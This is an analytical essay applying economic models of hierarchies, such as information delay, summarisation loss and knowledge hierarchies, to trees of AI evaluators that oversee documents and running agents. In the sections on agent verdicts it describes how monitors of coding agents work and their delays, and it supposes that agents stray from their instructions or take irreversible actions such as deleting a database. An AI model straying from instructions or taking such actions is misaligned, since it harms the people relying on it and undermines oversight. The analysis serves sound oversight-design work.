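Crowding out happens because a firm combines information to make one decision. Suppose 1,024 firms each have to choose the better of two projects, and a manager can compare two projects in one period. If each firm has one manager, they all finish in one period. If the firms merge and want to choose the best 1,024 of all 2,048 projects, they need more than ten periods. This is also why a large firm cannot match the costs of several small ones by copying what they do, although it could in production. If each division makes its own forecast, the data are older than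 those a small firm would use by the time someone has added the forecasts up. If nobody adds them up, the divisions are in effect separate firms.

To isolate the effect of delay, Van Zandt and Radner compare a firm whose human managers take time to process data with one that may have to pay for data but can process them instantly. If demand at each office is independent of demand at the others and the loss is the square of the total error, the firm that processes data instantly has the same average cost at any size. The firm with human managers has a maximum efficient size because, as it grows, most of its data become old and the benefit per office of processing them falls to zero.

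A firm gains from growing despite the delay if all offices follow a common trend, differ only by random noise, and the loss depends on the average error per office. A large firm can then scale up the forecast that a small firm would make without reading any more data, which lowers its average cost. Batch models rule out this possibility because they require a firm to read data from every office before it decides. In Van Zandt and Radner's model, the firm chooses its decision rule, so it can combine a few recent figures with older ones or ignore most of its offices.

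If offices also have lasting differences of their own, delay can outweigh the benefit of sharing information. Van Zandt and Radner construct an example in which the best firm has a single office, although a firm with instant processing would still gain from growing. Even a firm with instant processing has a maximum efficient size if unpredictable shocks hit all offices together and the loss is the square of the total error, because the errors add up instead of cancelling.

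### When the top office costs more than it contributes

Van Zandt and Radner treat a firm as making one central decision at a time, while real firms leave many decisions to lower levels. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models an organisation that divides a resource, such as capital, among "shops" whose needs keep changing. Each office receives a budget from the office above and divides it among its subordinates, using information passed up from below.

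An office with *s* subordinates contributes

$$\sigma^2 (s-1)\, b^{L},$$

where σ² measures how much the shops' needs vary, *b* is the share of its value that information keeps from one period to the next, and *L* is the age of the information. An office with one subordinate contributes nothing because it has nothing to divide. The age *L* equals α*h* + ln *n*, where *n* is the number of shops below the office, *h* is its tier counted from the bottom, and α is a fixed delay for each tier. Running the office costs *ws*, where *w* is the cost of handling one subordinate.

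If the organisation removes its top office, the parts below become independent. This is worth doing when the office contributes less than it costs, so the top office is worth keeping only if

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{s}\right) b^{L} > \frac{w}{\sigma^2}.$$

The left side shrinks as the organisation grows because *L* increases, but the right side stays the same, so for any positive *w* there is a size beyond which the top office is not worth its cost. Its staff work hard and report honestly, but their information is too old to be useful, and perfect monitoring would not reduce the delay.

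Suppose every office has a span of 8, α is one period and *b* is 0.9025, as in the sales example. A top office above 512 shops is worthwhile if *w* is less than 34% of σ². This threshold falls to 25% for 4,096 shops and 18% for 32,768. If *w* is 10% of σ², the largest worthwhile hierarchy has six tiers of offices and 262,144 shops. Van Zandt's general upper bound, which allows for any combination of spans, is about 5.6 billion shops in the same case. His result proves that a limit exists but gives little indication of where it is.

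The limit disappears if managers cost nothing, since a new top office then always adds at least a little value. AI evaluators may bring *w* close to zero for most of a hierarchy, but a human at the root still costs something. Whether a human root is worthwhile therefore depends on whether decisions based on the organisation's oldest information are worth the time of its most expensive member.

### Why lower offices should decide

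An organisation can grow larger if its lower offices make some of the decisions. An office that looks after eight shops has to combine only eight sets of figures, so it can act on information that head office would receive much later.

With the same numbers as before, a single office that divides resources among all 4,096 shops achieves about 38% of what perfect, up-to-date coordination would achieve. Four tiers of offices with a span of 8, each deciding for its own subordinates, achieve about 70%. The lowest tier provides 91% of the four-tier total and the top office less than 0.1%. Moving resources among eight neighbouring shops captures most of the possible gain, and the lowest offices do this with the freshest data.

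Delegating to an extra tier adds wages and makes the information of every office above it α periods older. But with too few tiers, an organisation's size is limited even if managers are paid nothing. In a three-tier organisation with a root, a layer of offices and a layer of shops, the root's information loses nearly all its value as the number of shops grows. The best size for each office and its shops then approaches the best size for an independent two-tier organisation.

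When change is faster, the best organisation is smaller and leaves more decisions to its lower levels. If managers cost nothing and the number of tiers is fixed, the best span for the top office is 1 − 1/ln *b*, which is about 20 when *b* is 0.95, 10 when it is 0.9 and 5 when it is 0.8. Lower offices should have smaller spans, because a slow office also delays every office above it. In the refinery data that Patacconi cites, however, spans are narrower higher up. Van Zandt's result on spans relies partly on numerical tests, and his draft is marked as preliminary.

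Information loses less value on its way to the top if managers work faster, just as it does if the firm's environment changes more slowly. If managers halve the time they need for each task, information that used to keep 90% of its value while they worked keeps about 95%. Van Zandt concludes that better information technology should lead to larger and more centralised firms, but that it may also make each firm's competitors move faster, which has the opposite effect.

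### More data or fresher data

An organisation can also respond to change without altering the range of its activities, by changing how much information it gathers. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, consider a firm that tracks a single drifting quantity through imperfect observations. If it combines *n* observations, random errors partly cancel, but the managers need about log₂ *n* periods to combine them. With free managers and a new sample in every period, the average squared error is

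$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n} + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil\, \sigma_v^2,$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the error in one observation and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the drift in one period. If the drift variance is 1% of the error variance, the best sample has 64 observations. At 10% the best sample has eight, and above 50% the firm should use a single new observation.

If managers cost nothing, the best staff size always falls as the quantity changes faster. If they have to be paid, the staff should also be small when the quantity hardly changes, because one manager can work slowly through a large sample without falling behind. The best staff size is then largest at intermediate speeds of change. Meagher and colleagues call this last result a conjecture, since they tested it only on numerical examples.

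*Market Contingent Managerial Hierarchies*, a later paper by Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt, models a firm that has to choose a new product while consumer tastes change. Faster managers let the firm process more information, but fewer of them can do the same work. If managers cost nothing, these two effects on the number of managers cancel. If they have to be paid, the firm employs fewer of them. This is compatible with Van Zandt's prediction of larger firms, which is about how many activities a firm should coordinate rather than the staff needed for a given decision.

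The available evidence does not show which effect is stronger. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms. Ewens and Giroud find that companies reduced the number of layers in their hierarchies after adopting AI. A company can do that by employing fewer managers or by giving each manager more subordinates, so the finding fits more than one model.

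### Finished work and running agents

A proof or report does not change after its author has finished it. In the terms of the sales example, γ is 1, so a verdict that takes 84 minutes is as accurate as the same verdict delivered at once. The only drawback of the delay is the wait, and staleness does not limit the size of an evaluator tree, even one with enough evaluators to read every claim.

An AI agent working on a task with many steps may do something new before the verdict arrives. Suppose the tree takes a snapshot of 4,096 running agents and estimates how far each has strayed from its instructions. As in the previous section, AI evaluators need a minute per item and the human needs an hour for the last eight reports. If 95% of any deviation remains after a minute, the snapshot explains about 44% of the variance in the agents' current deviations when the lowest evaluators finish, after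 eight minutes. It explains about 9% when the last of the three AI layers finishes, after 24 minutes, and 0.02% when the human finishes, after 84 minutes.

The 95% figure is only an illustration, and the right one depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Whether an agent is about to delete a file can change within seconds, while a model's tendency to ignore instructions may last until developers retrain it. It therefore makes sense to let the lowest evaluators stop an agent without approval and to leave questions about the model's general behaviour to the human. Work is divided the same way in Van Zandt's hierarchy, where the lowest offices do most of the useful work when conditions change quickly.

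A model's general tendencies also change during a training run. Developers can test a saved copy, but training continues while they do. If they save a copy every hour and the tree needs 84 minutes to reach a verdict, a newer version always exists by the time the verdict arrives. They then face the choice that Meagher and colleagues describe. Suppose the tendency they are measuring has a γ of 0.95, and the random noise in a single test result has the same variance as the tendency itself. Combining 4,096 results takes at least 13 periods, and the combined result explains about 26% of the tendency's current variance. Combining eight results takes four periods and explains about 59%.

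A small sample works only for common faults. Eight tests will almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in a thousand tasks, so a developer worried about rare faults has to read more tests, and the answer will be more out of date by the time they have it.

### How long verdicts on AI agents take

IT Brief Australia, a trade publication, describes a monitor that OpenAI built with GPT-5.4 Thinking to check its internal coding agents. The monitor reviews each interaction within 30 minutes after it ends and sends suspicious cases to people. Every alert therefore arrives after the interaction is over, and an action near the start of a long session may be hours old by then. OpenAI says that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

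AI reviewers often respond to pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) within seconds or minutes, according to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026). The people who maintain the software often take longer to decide. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests from five AI coding agents. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. The averages were much higher, at about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, because some requests waited a very long time.

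A quick decision may mean that nobody looked closely. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that reviews of Codex's pull requests took a tenth of the usual time, but could not establish how thorough they were. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output with AI. Among changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written ones took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance.

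A pull request, like a finished report, stays the same while it waits for review, but other developers and agents keep changing the code around it. A reviewer can therefore judge the change correctly but miss that it no longer fits. How out of date a verdict is depends on how long the review takes and how quickly the surrounding code, or a running agent's behaviour, changes.

Developers can keep a verdict from going out of date by pausing the work until it arrives. As with a finished report, the delay then only means waiting. Pausing matters most before actions that nobody can undo. In the forecasting models, a deviation fades with time and the organisation can correct its next decision, but a deleted database does not come back. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a checkpoint after an irreversible deployment can only document the result. It also advises developers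 to decide in advance whether a review pauses one action, the agent's whole course of action, the code repository or the whole fleet of agents. A wider pause keeps more of the situation unchanged but leaves more agents idle.

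## What an honest summary leaves out

Even a verdict that arrives immediately can mislead, because reports are shorter than the material behind them. This causes no trouble in Radner's model, where a total is one number however many figures go into it, and the results of other associative operations are just as compact. Most reports on a piece of work can't be condensed this way. Evaluators can read and write only so much, so they have to choose what to pass on, and even an honest, careful evaluator can leave out something the reader needed.

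### From two million tokens to 500

Suppose checking one claim in the running example produces 500 tokens of findings, or roughly 375 words about what the evaluator looked up and what seemed wrong. Checking all 4,096 claims then produces about two million tokens. Suppose also that no report may be longer than 500 tokens, so each evaluator must condense 4,000 tokens into 500. The 512 evaluators at the bottom write 256,000 tokens in total, the 64 above them write 32,000, and the next eight write 4,000. The human reads those 4,000 tokens and writes a 500-token verdict.

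A defect in one claim appears in the verdict only if the evaluator who found it, an evaluator in each of the two layers above, and the human each in turn judge it worth mentioning. If each of these four readers mentions a real defect 90% of the time, the shares multiply as in Williamson's formula, so 73% of the defects reach the human and 66% reach the verdict.

The 90% is also generous for the upper layers. An evaluator in the bottom layer has about 62 tokens for each claim, one in the second layer has eight, and one in the third has one. A defect that took two sentences to explain in the first report may have to share the third report with 511 other claims.

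With perfect monitoring, the human would see that all 584 AI evaluators read everything in front of them and reported honestly, but she still would not know which sentences they had left out.

### Why nobody higher up can restore it

Information theory has a general result about this, the data-processing inequality. In words, no later step can recover what an earlier summary dropped. Let $Y$ be the answer to the question the human cares about, such as whether she can rely on the document. Let $X_0$ be all the findings and $X_1$ to $X_4$ the reports written by each layer in turn. The mutual information $I(Y; X)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ on average. If each layer works only from what the layer below wrote, then

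$$I(Y; X_0) \ge I(Y; X_1) \ge I(Y; X_2) \ge I(Y; X_3) \ge I(Y; X_4).$$

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a short proof that the best decision based on all the findings is at least as good as the best decision based on a summary of them. Someone who has all the findings could write the same summary, decide by whatever rule its reader would have used, and make exactly as many mistakes as the reader. The argument does not work in reverse, because the reader cannot reconstruct the findings from the summary, just as nobody can recover the vote counts from groups that report only which side won.

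The loss at the first step is $I(Y; X_0 \mid X_1)$, which is how much more someone who had already read the reports could learn about $Y$ from the findings. If this is zero, the reports can fully replace the findings for that question. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that this measure describes an ideal decision-maker. A real reader can do worse with the full findings than with a good summary, for example because the important parts are hard to find among two million tokens.

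The inequality also holds when the superior knows more than the report's writer. She may draw a better conclusion from the report than the writer did, but she could have done at least as well with all the findings if she had been able to absorb them.

### How much is lost depends on the question

For some questions, short summaries can keep all the information needed for the answer. To find out whether any claim in a document is false, each evaluator can pass up a single bit, "yes" if any of the eight items below is a "yes" and "no" otherwise. If the bits at the bottom are correct, the bit at the root is too, whether the document has 4,096 claims or four million.

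| Question | What evaluators pass up | Most that the top report must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Is any claim false? | Yes or no | 1 bit |
| How many claims are false? | A count | 13 bits |
| Which claims are false? | A list of claim numbers | 4,096 bits |
| Is the whole sound, and how good is it? | No fixed format is enough | Possibly all the findings |

If writing a claim's number takes about five tokens, a 500-token report can list about 100 false claims. That is enough if 1% of the claims are false, which would be 41, but far too few if 10% are, which would be about 410.

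The last question is harder because an evaluator cannot tell which details will matter. Suppose one of the 512 bottom evaluators finds that the document misstates a sample size in a background section. The error looks like a slip, so the evaluator leaves it out to make room for something more serious. If the document's main conclusion depends on that number, the human would have wanted to know about the error, but only someone who had read both parts could have known that it mattered. Ratings don't solve the problem, because a section that is slightly careless throughout and one that is excellent apart from a fatal error may both get seven out of ten.

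Even a single bit leaves out how sure the evaluators were. If they wrongly flag 0.1% of true claims, a document with no false claims will still produce a "yes" at the root 98% of the time. The human then needs to know which claims they flagged and why.

Garicano and Prat describe a 1986 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz in which evaluators can only accept or reject a project. If two evaluators each accept 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, requiring both to accept lets through 81% of good projects and 4% of bad ones. Requiring only one acceptance lets through 99% of good projects and 36% of bad ones. Garicano and Prat use the model to explain why established firms, which have a reputation to protect, put new products through many layers of approval and lose some good ideas as a result.

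### Managers with limited attention

*A Theory of Hierarchies Based on Limited Managerial Attention* (Geanakoplos and Milgrom 1988; journal version 1991) made the choice of what to learn part of the theory of organisations. Its managers share the same objective, choose what to know, and may fail to understand subtle messages. In earlier team theory, the analyst decides what each member knows.

As Garicano and Prat set out the model, a firm divides resources among units without knowing exactly how high each unit's costs are. A manager of ability θ who spends time τ studying a unit sees its true cost level plus an error of

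$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\theta \tau},$$

where ε is random noise. More time or more ability makes the error smaller. Each manager hears from his superior only how much his part of the firm will receive, divides that amount among his subordinates, and tells them nothing else. The superior's reasons are lost on the way, but the firm gains because managers lower down have time to study their few units closely.

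The formula also implies that wider spans increase error. If an evaluator divides a fixed amount of time equally among 64 reports instead of eight, each report gets an eighth of the time and the error becomes eight times as large.

In this model, a firm employs fewer managers when their wages are higher and more when information is more valuable. As managers become more able, their number first rises and then falls, because poor managers are not worth their wages and a few excellent ones can find nearly all the possible savings. Better AI evaluators could similarly reduce the number of evaluators a tree needs.

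### Words that only one branch understands

Evaluators can fit more into 500 tokens if they and their readers share precise terms. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, published as an article in 2007, analyse why large organisations find this difficult. In their model, a salesman describes each customer's problem to an engineer, and the two can learn only *K* words. A word that covers many kinds of problem leaves the engineer with more work to find out which one the customer has. The expected cost of this extra work is

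$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, d(n_k),$$

where $p_k$ is how often the salesman uses word *k*, $n_k$ is the number of problems it covers, and $d$ is the cost of working out which of them is meant. The best language has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones.

Suppose evaluators in the tree find three kinds of error (wrong units, wrong dates and misquotations) but have only two words to describe them. In a branch that checks scientific claims, 80% of errors are wrong units and 10% are of each other kind. The best choice is one word for wrong units and another for everything else, which leaves readers with an average of 1.2 kinds of error to consider. In a branch that checks historical claims, 80% of errors are misquotations and 10% are of each other kind. If its evaluators have to use the scientific branch's words, their readers have to consider 1.9 kinds on average. If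 they can choose their own words, the average falls to 1.2.

A common language makes communication within each unit less precise, but separate languages make it hard for units to work together. Crémer and colleagues prove that units whose members are equally skilled should either share a language completely or have entirely separate ones. The trade-off limits how many different activities a firm can usefully combine. Since the model leaves incentives out, perfect monitoring would not raise the limit.

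Misunderstandings between units can be disastrous. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing everyone on board. The Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft", but Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaking the rules, and the Air Force pilots did not expect to meet an American helicopter. The investigators did not find any individual guilty.

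A firm can also keep separate languages and employ a manager who knows both. In Crémer and colleagues' model, a superior's role is to translate between them. Cheaper information technology makes common languages more attractive, which reduces the need for translators and for layers of management.

AI evaluators can learn hundreds of terms by reading a glossary, so *K* hardly limits them. But it does limit the human at the root, who may not know the precise terms that evaluators use. The eight evaluators who report to her have to translate those terms into plainer language, which takes more tokens to say the same thing.

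### Summaries of summaries

In 2021, OpenAI tried a summary tree on whole novels (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to keep summarising the summaries until one covered the whole book. People could judge the model's work quickly without having read the book, which is also the purpose of an evaluator tree. The final summaries were sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of summaries by people.

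A weak final summary may come from the short length limit or from summarising the same material several times. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, separated these causes using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Each game's designer could state all of its rules in 300 characters, and models that received this statement scored at least 4.6 out of 5 on average. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent summarised its own round and the note it had received in a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done in its fourth round.

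Liu then changed one thing at a time. The table shows results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its chain lost the most.

| What each new agent had to go on | Average score out of 5, rounds 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record of earlier rounds | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier rounds | 4.24 |

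Replacing the agent caused no loss. Summarising the full record once lost about 0.8 points, and summarising summaries lost another 1.8, or 70% of the total loss. Summarising summaries accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model that was also worse at summarising a full record.

The notes were poor because their writers did not yet know what mattered. Some rules became clear only after comparing several rounds, and the writers usually left out observations that made no sense by themselves. In games that GPT-6.1 Sol could solve alone within two rounds, its chain lost almost nothing. Telling the writers to record their evidence or list open questions made little difference. A fact stated correctly in one note appeared correctly in the next 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time.

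The 89% is close to the 90% assumed for the evaluator tree, but Liu's notes had room for every rule, while the tree's reports do not have room for every finding. The games are small and artificial, and Liu does not claim that the losses would be as large in real work, but the mechanism would apply to a tree. If the same odd result turns up once in each of 30 branches, every evaluator may reasonably leave it out as a one-off.

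Summaries can also change the meaning of what they keep. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies how a firm restriction weakens when one AI agent hands work to another. Its tests include shortening the text, which can turn an order to stop into a caveat, and repeating that everyone agrees, which can hide a dissenting view. In the evaluator tree, a warning not to use a dosage table until someone has rechecked it could reach the human as "minor concerns about dosage".

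### Reopening the source

The data-processing inequality applies only if the reader has no source besides the reports. If the human can open the material behind them, she can recover what the evaluators left out. Opening one of the reports she was given shows her the eight reports below it, which total 4,000 tokens. She can then open one of those, and one more step takes her to the findings on eight individual claims. She can therefore reach any claim by reading 12,000 more tokens, three times as much as she read at first.

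This works when a report gives her a reason to look further. If nobody mentioned the defect, she has to pick claims at random. Checking the findings on eight claims gives her only a 0.2% chance of seeing one particular defect. But if a tenth of all claims have the same hidden fault, she has a 57% chance of finding at least one example.

Garicano and Prat describe a related arrangement from early team theory, called management by exception. Team members work independently until one of them sees an agreed emergency signal. They then hold a meeting at a fixed cost and share everything they know. One member has to recognise the emergency from their own information alone, so the arrangement would miss the misstated sample size.

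AI systems can reopen the source far more often than a person can. Compaction, a common way to handle very long texts, has a model summarise what it has read whenever its context is nearly full. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a method that keeps the text outside the context instead. The model first sees only basic facts, such as the text's length and its opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and run copies of a language model on the pieces. At a recursion depth of 1, these copies are ordinary models, and at greater depths they can run copies of their own.

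A copy still sends back only a short answer. In the formal version of the idea in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the caller never receives the copy's intermediate work. Unlike with a report in the evaluator tree, the caller chose the question and can ask another about the same text, which may reveal something that rereading the first answer would not.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods using GPT-5 on tasks that need different amounts of the text:

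| Task | Length in tokens | What the answer depends on | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | Recursive, depth 1 | Recursive, depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6–11 million | A few documents out of 1,000 | 0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | Nearly every line | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | Nearly every pair of lines | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Only the first row really tests summarising. The texts in the other two tasks fit into GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens, so there was little or nothing to compact, and compaction scored about the same as the plain model. Even with the full text, GPT-5 failed when the answer depended on comparing many lines.

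The 20-point gap on BrowseComp-Plus may also be too large, because the compaction method used a smaller model for its summaries than the recursive method used for its copies. Recursion does not seem necessary there either, since OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent that could open the text as a file, scored 94%. But OpenCode scored only 5% on OOLONG-Pairs, where recursion made a large difference. Greater depth did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48% at depth 1 to 32% at depth 3, partly because errors in the model's code spread to the copies.

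### One agent or several with the same budget

If each handover loses information, one agent that keeps everything should do better than several that exchange messages. Earlier comparisons often favoured several agents, but those agents also did more computation. Tran and Kiela therefore compared a single agent with five kinds of team, and gave the single agent and each team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before it answers. They tested four models on questions that require several connected facts.

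The main comparison is between a single agent and a chain of agents, in which a planner breaks the question into steps, one agent after another works on a step and passes a message on, and a final agent combines the results. With a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average and the chain answered 37.9%. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6% and 38.7%. The chain did better only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

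The results for the other teams fit the explanation that messages lose information. With 10,000 tokens, teams whose members each received the whole question scored between 42.0% and 42.3%, almost as high as the single agent. A team that worked on separate parts of the question in parallel scored 39.9%. The pattern was less clear with smaller budgets, because splitting the tokens among several agents also left each one less room to think.

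Tran and Kiela also looked at 124 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly as a single agent but incorrectly as a chain. In 23 of them, the chain's reasoning contained the correct answer, but its final answer left it out. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases where only the chain was right.

Several agents did better than one once the single agent could no longer make good use of its context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but with 70% replaced, the chain of agents was clearly better. The chain's separate steps may have helped filter out the random tokens. But all these questions were short enough for one agent to read in full. The evaluator tree has to divide its work because no evaluator can read two million tokens of findings, so the results are evidence only against dividing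 work that one agent could do alone.

### What longer context windows change

Longer context windows make it possible to remove layers, which saves time and means that findings are summarized fewer times on their way up. The eight evaluators just below the human each cover 512 claims, with findings that total 256,000 tokens. That just fits in GPT-5's window, so these evaluators could read the findings directly, and the layer of 64 evaluators below them could be removed. With a window of a million tokens, which Gemini 3.1 Pro has, three evaluators could read all the findings and report straight to the human. Each finding would then be summarized once before it reached her, instead of three times. If Liu's results carry over, this would remove the largest part of the loss.

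In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, an agent's chance of failing at each step depends on how much text it is carrying. Handing over to a fresh agent clears the context but adds a cost for starting from a summary. The paper assumes that a longer summary never raises this cost if it contains everything a shorter one would. Longer context windows therefore help only if models can use them well.

Whether models can do this depends, again, on the question. Zhang and colleagues note that the best models can reliably find a single fact in more than a million tokens, but have trouble with much shorter texts when nearly every line matters. They tested GPT-5, from August 2025, and newer models may cope better. A tree can probably be very flat if the task is to find one glaring error, but judging the quality of the whole document still requires evaluators who read small parts closely.

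Longer windows also don't help the human. If she reads 4,000 tokens about 4,096 claims, she gets about one token per claim, whether the reports come from three evaluators or 584. Reading for four times as long would give her about four tokens per claim, but only about half a token if there were also eight times as many claims.

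## Passing hard problems up to scarcer experts

An organisation can spare the person at the top a lot of reading by sending her only the cases that nobody below her can settle. A factory worker who cannot fix a machine asks the foreman. If the foreman cannot fix it either, he asks an engineer, and the head of the factory hears only about the few faults that none of them can fix. Economists call this a knowledge hierarchy. Luis Garicano worked out the theory in a 2000 paper, in which knowledge is costly to learn and experts have limited time to answer questions.

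### Who learns what

*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014), a survey of the research that followed, sets out the model. Each worker meets one problem per period and produces one unit of output if somebody solves it. Problems are ranked from the most common to the rarest, and *F*(*z*) is the share of problems that someone can solve after learning the first *z* units of the ranking. Each unit costs *c* to learn. Someone who works alone starts with the most common problems and stops when the expected output from solving the next one no longer covers the cost of learning it.

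Experts gain more than workers from learning to solve rare problems because they meet them more often. Suppose a problem comes up once in 1,000 periods, and knowing how to solve it uses up 0.005 units of output per period. A worker alone would gain 0.001 units per period from this knowledge, while an expert who takes questions from 20 workers would gain 0.02, so only the expert should learn it.

The helping cost, *h*, is the share of a period that an expert spends on each problem that reaches her. Garicano assumes that she spends this time even if she does not know the answer, because she has to understand the problem first. The worker who asks loses no time. Hierarchies are useful only if *h* is below 1, meaning that helping takes less time than producing.

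Workers in the model know when they cannot solve a problem, but they do not know who can. If they did, they could take each problem straight to the right specialist, and the organisation would not need layers. Garicano proved that, in the best arrangement, some people only produce and the others only answer questions. No two layers learn to solve the same problems. Workers learn to solve the common ones, each layer above learns to solve rarer ones, and each layer is smaller than the one below.

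Workers should learn to solve the more common problems and leave the rarer ones to experts. Suppose instead that workers can solve a problem that comes up 1% of the time, and experts one that comes up 5% of the time. If the two groups swap what they know, and both problems are equally costly to learn, the organisation still solves both problems at the same learning cost, but the experts receive four fewer questions for every 100 problems.

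### How many experts each layer needs

The time that a layer needs is *h* times the number of problems that reach it. If $n_0$ workers meet one problem each, and $Z_{l-1}$ is everything that the workers and the layers below layer *l* know between them, then layer *l* needs

$$n_l = h\, n_0 \left[1 - F(Z_{l-1})\right]$$

people. The expression in square brackets is the share of problems that nobody below has solved.

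Suppose 10,000 workers meet one problem each, every layer solves 80% of the problems it receives, and *h* is 0.25.

| | Problems received | People needed | Problems solved | Share of all problems solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |
| First layer of experts | 2,000 | 500 | 1,600 | 96% |
| Second layer | 400 | 100 | 320 | 99.2% |
| Third layer | 80 | 20 | 64 | 99.84% |
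| Fourth layer | 16 | 4 | 12.8 | 99.97% |
| Fifth layer | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.56 | 99.99% |

These numbers also determine the spans. Each first-layer expert serves 20 workers, because an expert has time for four problems per period and a worker sends up one problem every five periods. Higher up, each expert has five subordinates, since each layer passes on a fifth of the problems it receives. The helping cost does not affect these higher spans. If it fell by half and nobody's knowledge changed, each first-layer expert could serve 40 workers, but every expert above would still have five subordinates.

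The hierarchy saves a great deal of learning. Suppose each course teaches a person to solve 80% of the problems that remain at any stage. If the 10,000 workers had to solve 99.2% of the problems without help, each would need three courses, or 30,000 courses in total. With two layers of experts, 10,600 people solve the same share by taking one course each.

### When the next layer stops paying

An expert in this example has time for four problems per period and solves 3.2 of them. Another layer is worth adding if an expert costs less than the value of 3.2 solved problems. The number of problems that reach the layer does not matter, because a layer that receives fewer problems needs fewer experts. If one layer is worth adding, and experts in every further layer cost the same and still solve 80% of the problems they receive, the organisation should always add another.

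A hierarchy can have only so many layers if the remaining problems become harder to learn to solve. Suppose the share of problems beyond point *z* in the ranking is 1/(1 + *z*). For each layer to solve 80% of the problems it receives, the workers have to learn four units of the ranking, the first layer of experts 20, the second 100, the third 500 and the fourth 2,500. Suppose also that a person's time costs 0.5 solved problems and each unit of knowledge costs 0.005. An expert then costs 0.6 solved problems in the first layer, 1.0 in the second, 3.0 in the third and 13 in the fourth. The first three layers are worth their cost, but the fourth is not, even if it learns less.

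A limit on the number of layers does not limit the size of the organisation, because a firm with twice as many workers can employ twice as many experts in every layer, which doubles both its costs and its output. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this feature of the basic model unappealing, since it implies that a corner shop would be run by the same hierarchy as Walmart, using only a few minutes of its time.

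### One person at the top

The size of a hierarchy becomes important if it can have only one person at the top. Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg (2011), in *The Impact of Trade on Organization and Productivity*, build this into their model, on the grounds that chief executives have skills and unspoken knowledge that are hard to replicate. If *N* workers meet one problem each and a share *p* of all problems reaches the top, the person there needs *hNp* periods to deal with them. She has only one, so

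$$N \le \frac{1}{hp}.$$

In the example, an expert directly above the workers receives 20% of their problems and can serve 20 workers. With one layer between them, she receives 4% and can serve 100. She can serve 500 with two layers in between, 2,500 with three and 12,500 with four, so the fifth layer needs only 0.8 of an expert for 10,000 workers.

The formula gives a ceiling for any given *p*, but the organisation can reduce *p* by adding a layer, which costs extra salaries, or by teaching the people below to solve more problems themselves. The next table compares the lowest possible cost per solved problem for these options. It assumes that *h* is 0.25, that a person's time costs 1 per period, and that a unit of knowledge costs 0.3 and solves 63% of the remaining problems, wherever they are in the ranking.

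| Workers | One expert directly above the workers | One expert at the top and a layer of experts below her |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 1.59 | 1.46 |
| 45 | 1.78 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 1.45 |

With no middle layer, the firm's cost per solved problem is lowest at about seven workers. To grow beyond that, it has to train all its workers to ask fewer questions, and this training soon costs more than adding a layer. With one middle layer, the cost per solved problem is lowest at around 45 workers, and it is lower than the smaller firm's.

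Caliendo and Rossi-Hansberg find the same pattern in general when problems have this distribution. For a given number of layers, average cost first falls and then rises with output. Each extra layer lowers the minimum average cost and raises the output at which it is reached. An organisation that can always add another layer therefore has no maximum efficient size. In their model, demand for a firm's product limits its growth. The gain from a better organisation is modest in their calibration to the US economy, where freer trade raises the productivity of a firm that only just finds exporting worthwhile by about 1%.

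The theory implies a maximum size only if *p* cannot fall below some level. Suppose 1% of all problems require the owner's personal decision, however much everyone else knows. With *h* at 0.25, the owner can then serve at most 400 workers, and adding layers will not raise that number. A human who must settle some share of cases herself faces the same kind of limit, even if developers can copy the AI experts below her and those experts know more than she does.

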